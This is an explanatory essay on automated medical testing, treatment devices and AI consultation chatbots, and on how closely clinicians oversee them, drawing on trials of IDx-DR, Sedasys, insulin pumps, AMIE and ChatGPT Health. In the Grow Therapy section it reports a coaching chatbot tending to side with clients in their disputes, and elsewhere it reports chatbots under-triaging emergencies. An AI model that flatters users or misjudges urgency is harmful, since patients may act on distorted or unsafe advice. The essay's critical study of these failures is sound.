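Hospital laboratories use *autoverification* to release routine results without a specialist's review. After an analyser has measured a sample, a computer applies a set of fixed rules. If the result passes them all, it goes to the doctor who ordered the test. If it breaks any rule, a laboratory specialist looks at it first. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (2026) lists the usual rules, which fall into four broad groups:

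- **Equipment and sample.** The computer holds back results if control samples show that the analyser is unreliable, or if the analyser reports a problem such as a clot, a bubble or too little blood.
- **Range.** A result has to lie within what the analyser can measure and within limits set by the laboratory. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (2026), the laboratory based its limits on six years of past results and reviewed them with hormone specialists. Dangerously high or low values go to a person.
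- **Change from the last result.** This rule, called a *delta check*, can reveal a mislabelled sample as well as a sudden change in the patient. One laboratory allows HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, to change by up to 8.5% of its previous value. A rise from 7.0 to 7.4 passes, while a rise from 7.0 to 7.8 does not.
- **Consistency.** Some results constrain each other. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, for example, so it can't be the larger of the two.

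A hospital may need many such rules. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a system at Zhongshan Hospital with 359 rules for 60 tests.

About 80% of results typically pass. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports that 78.9% of 83,699 blood-clotting samples did. Each of the four clotting tests passed more than 90% of the time, but a single failure held back the whole sample. For HbA1c, four versions of a system released between 78.8% and 83.7% of results, according to *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*. Experienced staff reviewed the samples that one version had held back and confirmed that the rules had identified them correctly. That review provides little evidence about errors among the results that passed.

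The main standards are AUTO10-A and AUTO15 from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, an American standards body. Laboratories use them to design their systems but choose many of the limits themselves, so two hospitals that follow the same standard may differ in which results they release without a specialist.

### What makes a specialist less necessary

Six conditions explain much of why these tests can work without an expert reader. Each of them can fail.

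A test is easier to report without a specialist if it answers a narrow question, but it can then leave other diseases unreported. IDx-DR looks only for diabetic eye disease, although a photograph of the retina can show other conditions. In the pivotal trial, the reading centre found that 11 of 819 participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software did not flag six of them, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had glaucoma. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The software was not designed to detect either disease, but a patient may take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy. Tuberculosis software has the same limitation, which matters more in triage than in screening because someone who comes to a clinic with a cough still needs an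 explanation for it after the software has ruled out tuberculosis.

Developers also need a reliable way to establish the right answer, because experts reading photographs can miss disease. In the IDx-DR trial, a scan that measures the retina's thickness found macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) in 19 participants, but expert readers identified only six of those cases from photographs. If the experts' readings had been the only standard, software could have missed the other 13 cases without being marked wrong. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study in which experts graded the same photographs that the software saw. Sensitivity was ten percentage points lower in the trial, probably in part because the standard was stricter.

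The system has to recognise bad input. Laboratory analysers do this well because a clot or a bubble leaves measurable signs, but the Indian eye-screening software accepted 46 of 50 eyes that humans considered ungradable. Even good rules miss some errors. Suppose a nurse swaps the labels on blood samples from two new patients and both sets of results look normal. Neither patient has an earlier result for a delta check, so the computer releases both reports under the wrong names.

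Patients who test positive should see a clinician, or at least have a better test, before starting treatment. This limits the harm from false alarms, because an eye specialist can examine a healthy patient and send them home. The safeguard fails if patients cannot or do not reach the clinician, as happened with nearly half of those referred immediately in Rwanda. It can also fail if false alarms fill the specialist's clinic and delay care for people who are ill.

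Misses are less dangerous when harm develops slowly or doctors can reverse it. Retinopathy often develops slowly enough for the next annual test to catch a missed case. If the software missed 13% of cases each year and the misses were unrelated, it would miss fewer than 2% twice in a row. But it might miss the same faint damage both times, and many patients will not return after a year. Missing tuberculosis is more dangerous because a person with undetected disease can infect others. Missing a very high potassium level is more dangerous still, since it can stop the heart within hours. The rules at Zhongshan Hospital therefore hold back critical potassium results for a person to review.

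The sixth condition is that the realistic alternative is no test. The argument from a lack of clinicians depends on this. In MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health*, Devin Mann, who directs digital health innovation at the New York hospital system, describes a "missing workforce" that AI could supply. His colleague Paul Testa says that only about 15% of eligible patients in the US have retinopathy screening and that full automation could bring the figure close to 100%. His estimate is much lower than the "less than 50%" that Abràmoff and colleagues give, but on either figure many people go unscreened. Mann and Testa help develop AI for their own hospitals, so they are not neutral.

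The argument is strong where specialists are scarce, as Price's example of a clinic without an ophthalmologist also suggests. It is much weaker for a clinic that can send its photographs to a remote human reader, who might notice the glaucoma. A shortage also doesn't justify using a very inaccurate test, because one that misses most disease could leave patients worse off than no test if they stop seeking care. A country with too few radiologists may also have too few laboratories to test the people the software flags, or too few doctors to treat them.

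A shortage of specialists is not always needed to justify reporting tests without one. Hospital laboratories have specialists on hand but let computers release about four fifths of results, because the rules catch many faults and the doctor who ordered the test sees the number. In tuberculosis screening, the justification depends far more on the shortage. The software cannot recognise other lung diseases, and a person whose tuberculosis is missed can infect others, so using it in place of a skilled reader would be much harder to justify where one is available.

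## Automated treatment with a clinician nearby

A machine that gives drugs, delivers shocks or cuts tissue changes the body at once, so a clinician responsible for correcting its mistakes must be close enough to act before the damage is permanent. After a wrong test result, there is usually time for a second test.

### How close is close enough

Three things take time after such a machine goes wrong. Somebody has to notice the fault, a competent person has to reach the patient, and that person has to work out what is happening and take control. A clinician is near enough only if:

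time to notice + time to arrive + time to take over < time to irreversible harm

Suppose a patient stops breathing during an automated sedative infusion, and permanent brain damage would begin after 300 seconds. All the figures in the table are invented, and the real limit depends on the patient's health and the oxygen left in their lungs.

| Seconds | Anaesthetist next door | Anaesthetist across the hospital | Next door, late alarm |
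|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and call | 45 | 45 | 120 |
| Arrive | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Take over | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 165 | 345 | 240 |
| Time to spare | 135 | None (45 too late) | 60 |

The late alarm uses up more than half of the spare time, even though the anaesthetist is no further away. An alarm can be late if the machine relies on an oxygen sensor, because a patient who has been breathing extra oxygen can have normal readings for some time after they stop breathing.

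A nurse at the bedside can improve these figures without managing the whole case. If she stops the drug, lifts the patient's chin and pushes oxygen into the lungs with a bag and mask, the anaesthetist has much longer to arrive.

Blood pressure tablets allow far more time. NYU Langone has an AI assistant for patients who measure their blood pressure at home, and a human still takes part in each dose change, according to MedCity News. Mann expects dose changes to happen without a human within five years. Patients can now take six to nine months to reach their target pressure, largely because doses change in small steps that each require contact with a clinician.

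How quickly a clinician needs to respond depends on the fastest likely harm. High blood pressure does most of its damage over years, so a doctor can review a slightly high reading two days later. But too strong a dose of blood pressure medication can make someone faint and break a hip the same day, so a patient who reports dizziness needs a much quicker answer.

### Four devices as feedback loops

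Each of the four devices below measures something, applies a rule and acts. They differ in what happens when the rule fails.

| | Defibrillator | Automated insulin delivery | Sedasys | Prostate waterjet robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pads that record the heart's rhythm | Glucose sensor under the skin | Monitors of oxygen, breathing, heart, blood pressure and responsiveness | Ultrasound, which the surgeon watches |
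| Rule | Shock only certain rhythms | Adjust the dose to predicted glucose | Follow the clinician's dose rate, but cut it if breathing or oxygen falls | Follow the surgeon's plan |
| Action | Shock | Insulin | Propofol, a sedative | Jet of water that removes tissue |
| Limits | No shock for other rhythms | Maximum doses | Maximum starting rate and waits between increases | Edge of the planned area |
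| Alarm | Spoken instructions | Glucose alerts, lost signal | Yellow and red alarms | Mainly the surgeon's own view |
| Fallback | Chest compressions | Preset dose rate or injections | Drug stops and the team takes over | Surgeon stops the jet and finishes by hand |

An automated external defibrillator treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. The chance of survival falls with every minute before a shock, and an ambulance may take ten minutes. The device analyzes the heart's rhythm itself, so whoever is closest can deliver the shock.

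With most automated external defibrillators, a bystander presses a button to deliver the shock when the device prompts them, which formally puts a human in the loop. But the bystander cannot judge a heart rhythm, and the device will not deliver a shock for a rhythm it classifies as unsuitable. The bystander's real job is to attach the pads and make sure nobody is touching the patient.

Using an automated defibrillator takes very little skill. In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals* (1999), Gundry and colleagues asked 15 untrained schoolchildren to use one on a dummy. The children took 90 seconds on average, compared with 67 for trained ambulance staff. In *Outcomes of Rapid Defibrillation by Security Officers after Cardiac Arrest in Casinos* (2000), Valenzuela and colleagues followed 105 people with ventricular fibrillation, of whom 53% survived to leave hospital.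 Survival was 74% among those who received a shock within three minutes of a witnessed collapse and 49% among those who received it later.

The defibrillator has an easier task than most automated treatments because people attach it only to someone who has collapsed and is not breathing normally, when doing nothing is nearly always worse.

Automated insulin delivery runs day and night for years. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, software predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the insulin. Users of most systems still have to announce their meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly to keep up with the rise in glucose after eating.

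Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, gave a closed-loop system to two thirds of 168 people. In the treated group, glucose was in the target range for 71% of the day, up from 61%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. Kudva and colleagues (2025) tested automated delivery in 319 people with type 2 diabetes in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it.

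In automated insulin delivery, the person nearby is usually the patient, who may be asleep. Very low glucose also causes confusion, which can leave the patient unable to respond. For these reasons, the software reduces insulin before glucose gets too low, and some users share their readings with a parent or partner.

Other faults occur outside the dosing rule. If the tube under the skin is blocked, the software orders more insulin as glucose rises, but the insulin never reaches the patient. Within hours this can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The one case of ketoacidosis in Brown's trial followed a failure of this part of the pump. In 2024 the manufacturer Tandem recalled a phone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down. The FDA counted 224 injuries and no deaths.

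### Sedasys

Sedasys gave propofol to adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but too much stops a patient's breathing, and its US label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys was meant to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give the drug without an anaesthetist at the bedside.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the loop. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a first dose, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It tested responsiveness by speaking to the patient and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. The clinician had to wait three minutes between rate increases.

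If oxygen saturation fell to 92%, a yellow alarm sounded and the machine paused the propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the reading recovered. If oxygen fell very low or breathing stopped, a red alarm sounded and the machine stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure also set off an alarm but did not stop the drug, because the sedative might not be the cause. Clinicians could give an extra dose during any of these alarms, but the machine warned them if the problem was breathing or oxygen.

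In the main trial, 1,000 patients at eight centres received either propofol from Sedasys or the usual sedatives from a nurse. No anaesthetist had to be present.

| | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Low oxygen, upper gut | 12% | 17% |
| Breathing stopped for over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% |
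| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The trial's main measure combined how often, how far and for how long patients' oxygen levels fell. Sedasys met the standard for this measure in colonoscopy but not in examinations of the upper gut. The two groups received different drugs, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the machine from that of propofol. None of the 496 Sedasys patients died, but in a group that small the true risk of death could have been as high as about 0.6%.

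The longest pause in breathing with Sedasys lasted 124 seconds. In the invented example, the anaesthetist next door would have reached the room less than 20 seconds before such a pause ended. The bedside team therefore mattered most. The FDA required one team member, the person on the loop, to do nothing but monitor the patient, while the anaesthetist was near the loop.

The FDA also required an anaesthesia professional to be "immediately available", which it defined as on site to respond to an emergency, but it set no time limit in minutes. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the American Society of Anesthesiologists committee that reviewed Sedasys, told Gapinski (2016) that he could not tell whether this meant in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the institution. Both distances in the sedation example would satisfy the rule, even though the patient would suffer brain damage at the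 longer one.

The FDA was to use two follow-up studies to decide whether it could drop the requirement for an on-site anaesthetist. The first would record how staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the requirement in place. The second would follow 7,430 patients, and the requirement would stay after two rescues by an anaesthetist, or after one if poor training had made it necessary.

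According to NCSES's *Case study*, a US government summary, Sedasys went on the market in October 2014 and failed in March 2016. The summary attributes the failure to a lack of demand, opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the small number of procedures for which the machine was allowed.

Payment was a large part of the problem. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional, according to Gapinski. But the professional billed separately, while the supplies for Sedasys came out of the fixed payment for the procedure, so a hospital could lose money by choosing the cheaper option. The rule about the anaesthetist made the problem worse, because the only clinics that could use the machine were those with an anaesthetist, which had less need of it.

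The design had its own faults. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, note that the machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, and that its dosing schedule was too slow for quick procedures. The average procedure in two early studies took less than seven minutes, so a three-minute first dose was a considerable delay. *Robotic Anesthesia* adds that the machine could not deepen sedation just before a painful step, as an anaesthetist does.

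Little evidence suggests that harm to patients ended the project. Ethicon, the manufacturer, denied that safety played a part, and one hospital had used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records a 2015 recall in the most serious class, but the cause was disinfectant damage to the control unit's plastic. The commercial failure is therefore weak evidence against automated sedation. It is also weak evidence that an anaesthetist could safely have been further away, because the rule required one to be on site throughout.

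### Robots that carry out surgical steps

In surgery, some harm happens faster than anyone can react. A surgeon watching a robot can repair a bile duct it cuts, but can prevent the cut only if the robot moves slowly or shows its plan first. Otherwise, even a surgeon beside the patient can't intervene in time, and only limits set in advance can prevent the injury.

The waterjet robot in the table relies on such limits. The surgeon marks on an ultrasound image which part of an enlarged prostate to remove, and the robot removes it while the surgeon watches and keeps a foot on a pedal. *WATER* (Gilling et al., 2018) compared the robot with conventional surgery in 181 men. Removing the tissue took about four minutes with the robot and 27 without it, although the operations took about the same total time. The trial is good evidence for automating a planned movement, but it provides little evidence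 about automating surgical judgment because the robot does not decide what to cut.

Two research robots go further. *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes one that stitched together the cut ends of the bowel in live pigs. The robot tracked the tissue with a camera. A human operator chose among its plans and approved a new one if the tissue had changed shape.

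In *SRT-H* (2025), Kim and colleagues trained a robot on recordings of people doing part of a gallbladder removal. One model chose the next step and put it into words, and a second turned those words into movements. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery in all eight pig gallbladders in the test, correcting some of its own mistakes. But the organs had already been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could also be more than 30%.

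### Fixed rules, adaptive rules and learned rules

A defibrillator or a machine like Sedasys follows rules that engineers wrote down and can test one by one. An *adaptive* system changes some of its settings to suit the patient. The "bionic pancreas", for example, starts with only the user's weight and adjusts its insulin doses as it collects glucose readings. A *learned* system gets its rule from data or practice, and nobody writes it out. The rule may keep changing during use, or developers may freeze it after training.

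Researchers have tested adaptive insulin systems in randomised trials. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% over 13 weeks with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. There is much less evidence for learned anaesthesia systems. Four of the five studies in a table in *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* took place only in simulation.

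Trials in patients are now planned or under way. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a system that gives ciprofol, a sedative, during surgical abortion. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The trial compares the system with experienced anaesthetists and removes physicians from moment-to-moment dosing. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Reinforcement Learned Automated Anesthesia Systems During Painless Abortion* lists the trial as not yet enrolling. Clinical Trials Finder's *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* lists a related endoscopy trial, with 164 participants, as recruiting.

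Experience with older devices supports part of this work. It shows that a machine can adjust a fast-acting drug without a clinician approving each change, and that sensors, alarms and automatic stops can work in ordinary clinics. Developers can put the same safeguards around a learned system, so that it cannot exceed a maximum dose or keep giving the drug after the patient stops breathing.

The record does not show that a learned rule will choose sensible doses within those limits. A series of permitted doses can harm a patient, and the engineers can't read through a learned rule to find when it would give such a series. If the rule keeps changing during use, even a good trial may have tested a version that no longer exists.

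Small trials give little reassurance about rare failures. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* cites a 2017 study of 20 heart-valve patients in which automated sedation needed no manual override in 95% of cases, or all but one. With so few patients, the true override rate could be as high as 25%.

### Taking over in the middle of a case

An anaesthetist who has been present from the start knows how the patient reacted to the first dose and which problems have already occurred and resolved. Someone who arrives after an alarm has to work this out while the patient gets worse.

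A Japanese trial shows how much a machine can do before handing over to a clinician. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) studied 79 fairly healthy patients under general anaesthesia. A robotic system gave all of them the anaesthetic drugs, and a drug to raise blood pressure whenever it fell too low. Software also adjusted the fluids in one group, while anaesthetists adjusted them in the other. Blood pressure stayed at or above the minimum 82.0% of the time with automated fluids and 79.9% with manual control, and automation narrowly met the trial's standard for being no worse.

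In five of the 39 patients who received automated fluids, the system handed control to the anaesthetist because five doses in a row had not raised blood pressure enough. It measured pressure every two and a half minutes, so at least ten minutes passed between the first low reading and the fifth. The anaesthetists in the trial were present throughout. An anaesthetist arriving from another room might have given a sixth dose without knowing that five had already failed and that the patient's blood pressure had been low for at least ten minutes.

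Three other patients did not receive a muscle relaxant as intended. The causes were a blocked syringe pump, a drug that flowed back up the line and a badly placed electrode. A newcomer looking at the dosing screen might not have found any of these problems quickly.

Direct evidence on emergency takeovers from medical AI is scarce, but there is evidence on handovers between anaesthetists. Jones and colleagues examined the records of about 313,000 major operations in Ontario in *Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes* (2018). Death, readmission or a major complication followed 44% of operations with a complete handover and 29% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points.

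A randomised trial did not confirm the danger. Meersch and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care*, assigned 1,817 patients to have a handover or to keep the same anaesthetist. The corresponding rates were 30% with a handover and 33% without. Long and difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift, which may explain much of the Canadian result. A newcomer can evidently take over safely when the handover is planned and a colleague explains the case, but a clinician who answers a machine's alarm may have neither.

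Takeover times can vary widely between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The fastest took about two seconds and the slowest about 26. Anaesthesia is a different task, but a hospital that plans for the average clinician could also leave too little time for slower ones. In the sedation example, an anaesthetist next door who needed 200 seconds to understand the case, instead of 60, would be five seconds too late. Clinicians who rarely do the work by hand may also become slower at it over the years.

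Designers can shorten the takeover by having the machine alert staff before it reaches its limit, as Sedasys did with its yellow alarm. The alert should include a short history of the doses given, the patient's response and the reason for the alarm. Staff can also practise taking over, and the training for Sedasys included five simulated rescues. Matsuki and colleagues prevented the software from retaking control once an anaesthetist had taken over, which avoided a second handover in the same operation.

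## AI consultations with a clinician watching, reviewing later or absent

Chatbots that interview patients usually lack the alarms and screens of readings that anaesthetists have. They work with whatever patients type, and a conversation can look normal even when the chatbot makes a mistake.

A medical conversation is harder to leave to AI without a clinician than a test is. Retinal software takes a photograph of a retina and can reject a blurred one. A patient can write anything to a chatbot, in any order, so developers cannot test every input or write a rule for each. Patients also choose what to report, so someone with chest pain may call it indigestion, or ask about a rash and mention the pain only if the chatbot asks.

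Errors in conversation are hard to detect afterwards. A nodule that a radiologist misses is still on the image, where a colleague can find it later. But if a chatbot never asks about blood in a patient's stool, the transcript contains no sign of the bleeding, and a reviewer sees only a conversation about constipation.

The table compares four ways a clinician can be involved in or absent from such a conversation. The first two examples are versions of Google's AMIE. The third is a coaching chatbot from Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, and the fourth is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI offers directly to the public.

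| Example | What a clinician sees | When | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in a Boston clinic | Every message | As the patient receives it | On |
| g-AMIE | Transcript, case note and draft advice | After the interview, before the advice | In |
| Grow Therapy's coach | Alerts and a selection of conversations | After software raises an alert, or later | Near or out |
| ChatGPT Health | Nothing | Never | Out |

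### A physician watching every message

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician followed each chat live through a shared screen, and a different clinician saw the patient at the appointment.

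The watching physician had to stop the chat if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, was seriously distressed by the chat, or asked to stop, or if the physician saw a potential for clinical harm. The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but they spoke to three patients during or after the chat: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as being in the future.

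With only 100 patients, the true share of chats that need stopping could be as high as about 3%, or 30 a day in a service that handles 1,000. The patients were also at lower risk than average, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Even so, two of the 114 people who started a chat wanted to discuss one of the excluded subjects instead of the complaint on file. None of the patients went on to emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise someone who needed it. Patients also knew a physician was watching, which may have changed what they wrote.

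Eight weeks later, the researchers established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%), and had put it first for 55 (56%). Physicians who did not know which diagnoses and treatment plans were AMIE's and which were the clinicians' found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical and better value.

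This comparison put AMIE at a disadvantage because only the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record. It could also have favoured AMIE, because the clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment and no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients. If a clinician adopted AMIE's suggestion in one of those cases, AMIE may have received credit for an unconfirmed diagnosis.

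AMIE became more confident in its diagnoses as the chats went on, but its confidence did not predict whether the diagnoses were right. A hospital that sent only the low-confidence chats to a clinician would therefore have no good reason to expect the chats it left to AMIE to be safer.

Live watching uses more physician time than an ordinary appointment, since one physician watches the whole chat and another clinician still sees the patient. It makes sense for testing a system safely, but not for running a service. The telehealth company Alan uses a looser version for its chatbot Mo. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the chat, according to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. This way, a doctor could follow several chats at once. But 15 minutes is long enough for a patient to act on a wrong reply,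 and Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from Mo.

### A physician who releases the advice

In g-AMIE, one part of the system interviews the patient, while a second part checks each reply and rewrites it if it contains individual medical advice. The system then writes a case note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reads both with the transcript, edits them, and either releases the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

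The researchers tested this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario with g-AMIE, a fairly recently qualified primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who or what had conducted the interview.

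g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers considered important, while the two human groups asked about 40% and 52%. Its first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. The reviewing physicians released its message, sometimes after editing, in 93.3% of scenarios. But the human interviewers had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians normally form and share a diagnosis as they talk. The results are a poor guide to how well these clinicians treat patients in their own clinics.

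The restriction on advice mostly held. An evaluator judged that g-AMIE had given no individual advice in 90% of interviews and found no definite case of it in the rest. But it is not always clear what counts as medical advice, and three people who labelled earlier AMIE conversations for it agreed on only about 80% of the labels. If a patient asks whether a lump could be cancer and the chatbot says that most lumps are harmless, the patient may well take that as a diagnosis, even though no physician has approved one.

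Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving might be smaller compared with ordinary appointments, because most doctors talk faster than they type. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than those written by humans and took slightly more time to review.

The physicians' edits did not reliably improve the cases. Independent evaluators found that editing improved the diagnoses in only about four of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios and made them worse in 13. Reviewing a system that is already fairly accurate carries this risk. The reviewers believed that about 40% of the sections they read needed clinically important changes, so they were not editing only for style. They had no training in the task, but they did correct invented details and improve the follow-up plans. Still, the evaluators judged that the message to the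 patient lacked the right edits in 43.3% of scenarios.

In one case, g-AMIE left a pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could find this mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. But g-AMIE also failed to ask about more than a third of the warning symptoms, and a reviewer can only notice a missing question by thinking of it, which takes much the same work as conducting the interview. The button that arranges a follow-up conversation may therefore protect patients more than the ability to edit.

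Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both AMIE studies and employs many of the researchers. Neither study followed patients who relied on AMIE's advice without seeing a clinician.

### Software that chooses what clinicians see

Grow Therapy's chatbot supports people between therapy sessions, often when no therapist is available. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over about ten months. They argue that clinicians should not review every conversation, because people struggle to stay alert to rare events for more than half an hour, and they propose a three-layer alternative.

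1. **Design.** Psychologists write the chatbot's instructions, which allow it to help clients practise skills but not to diagnose, recommend drugs or handle a crisis. Before each release, staff test it on simulated clients, such as one who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking extra medication.
2. **Live monitoring.** A second language model examines each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the chatbot checks on the client and offers resources. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides when the client can use the chatbot again.
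3. **Later review.** Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians then read a selection, starting with the safety alerts. They also read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of the rest.

The reviewers found faults that no single conversation would have revealed. The monitoring software was unnecessarily sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services, so the company changed the software's threshold. The chatbot also tended to side with clients in their arguments with other people, partly because its memory held so much of the client's own account. The company shortened the chatbot's memory, and the scores for this problem improved.

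Scult and colleagues call the whole arrangement "human-on-the-loop". Under the definitions used here, the therapist who receives an alert is near the loop at best, because the paper gives no deadline for responding. An alert sent at two in the morning may wait until the therapist starts work, leaving the client with a paused chatbot and a crisis line number until then. The clinicians who read conversations later are out of the loop for that client, though they may protect future clients.

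The paper does not report how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those a clinician read or how many dangerous conversations it missed. It does report that reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations with low scores as in the others, but software with that fourfold difference could still miss most of the poor conversations. Suppose it gives low scores to 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and 20 of those are poor. At a quarter of that rate, 45 of the other 900 are also poor, so the software misses more than two thirds of the poor conversations. To catch most of them, it would have to flag more than 20% of all conversations.

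A conversation in which the system missed a danger would probably look like a good one. For example, a client might write that she has been giving her things away and finally feels calm. If the monitoring model does not flag this as a possible sign of suicide, the coach might congratulate her on feeling better, and the scoring model might give the reply a high score for warmth. The therapist would get no alert, and a reviewer would see the conversation only if it were in the random sample. If one conversation in 10,000 were like this, there would have been about 35 in the ten months, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

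The clients do have a therapist who can read their conversations and will usually see them again, a safeguard that someone using a public chatbot alone may not have. But the paper is weak evidence that this oversight works, because it has no comparison group and its figures on clients' mood come from software that rated their language. Three of its five authors are employees of the company, one is an adviser and one is working with it on other research. Independent researchers could test the monitoring by comparing its alerts with therapists' records and later emergencies. Some US states, including Illinois and Nevada, have restricted or banned AI chatbots in mental health care.

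### Public chatbots and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the company said in a news release that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". But people with symptoms will ask it whether they need a doctor, and nobody checks the answer.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool two days after its launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. The researchers, mostly from Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting messages, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

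ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 33 of 64 emergencies (52%), meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In all 33 cases it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This result attracted wide attention, but the 64 emergencies were variants of only four descriptions, which covered severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

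The study also shows that an irrelevant detail can change a chatbot's behaviour. One patient wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions of this message. When the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, the banner disappeared from all 16. It appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts.

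*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) questions the headline figure. The researchers gave the basic version of each description to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 but not ChatGPT Health itself. The table shows how many of 12 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. For the last two columns, the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's own style. Two language models classified the free-text answers, and where they disagreed the table gives both counts.

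| Emergency | Original test format | Patient's style, one-letter answer | Patient's style, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 12 | 3 or 6 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 12 | 7 or 8 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall under-triage | 17% | 21% | 50% |

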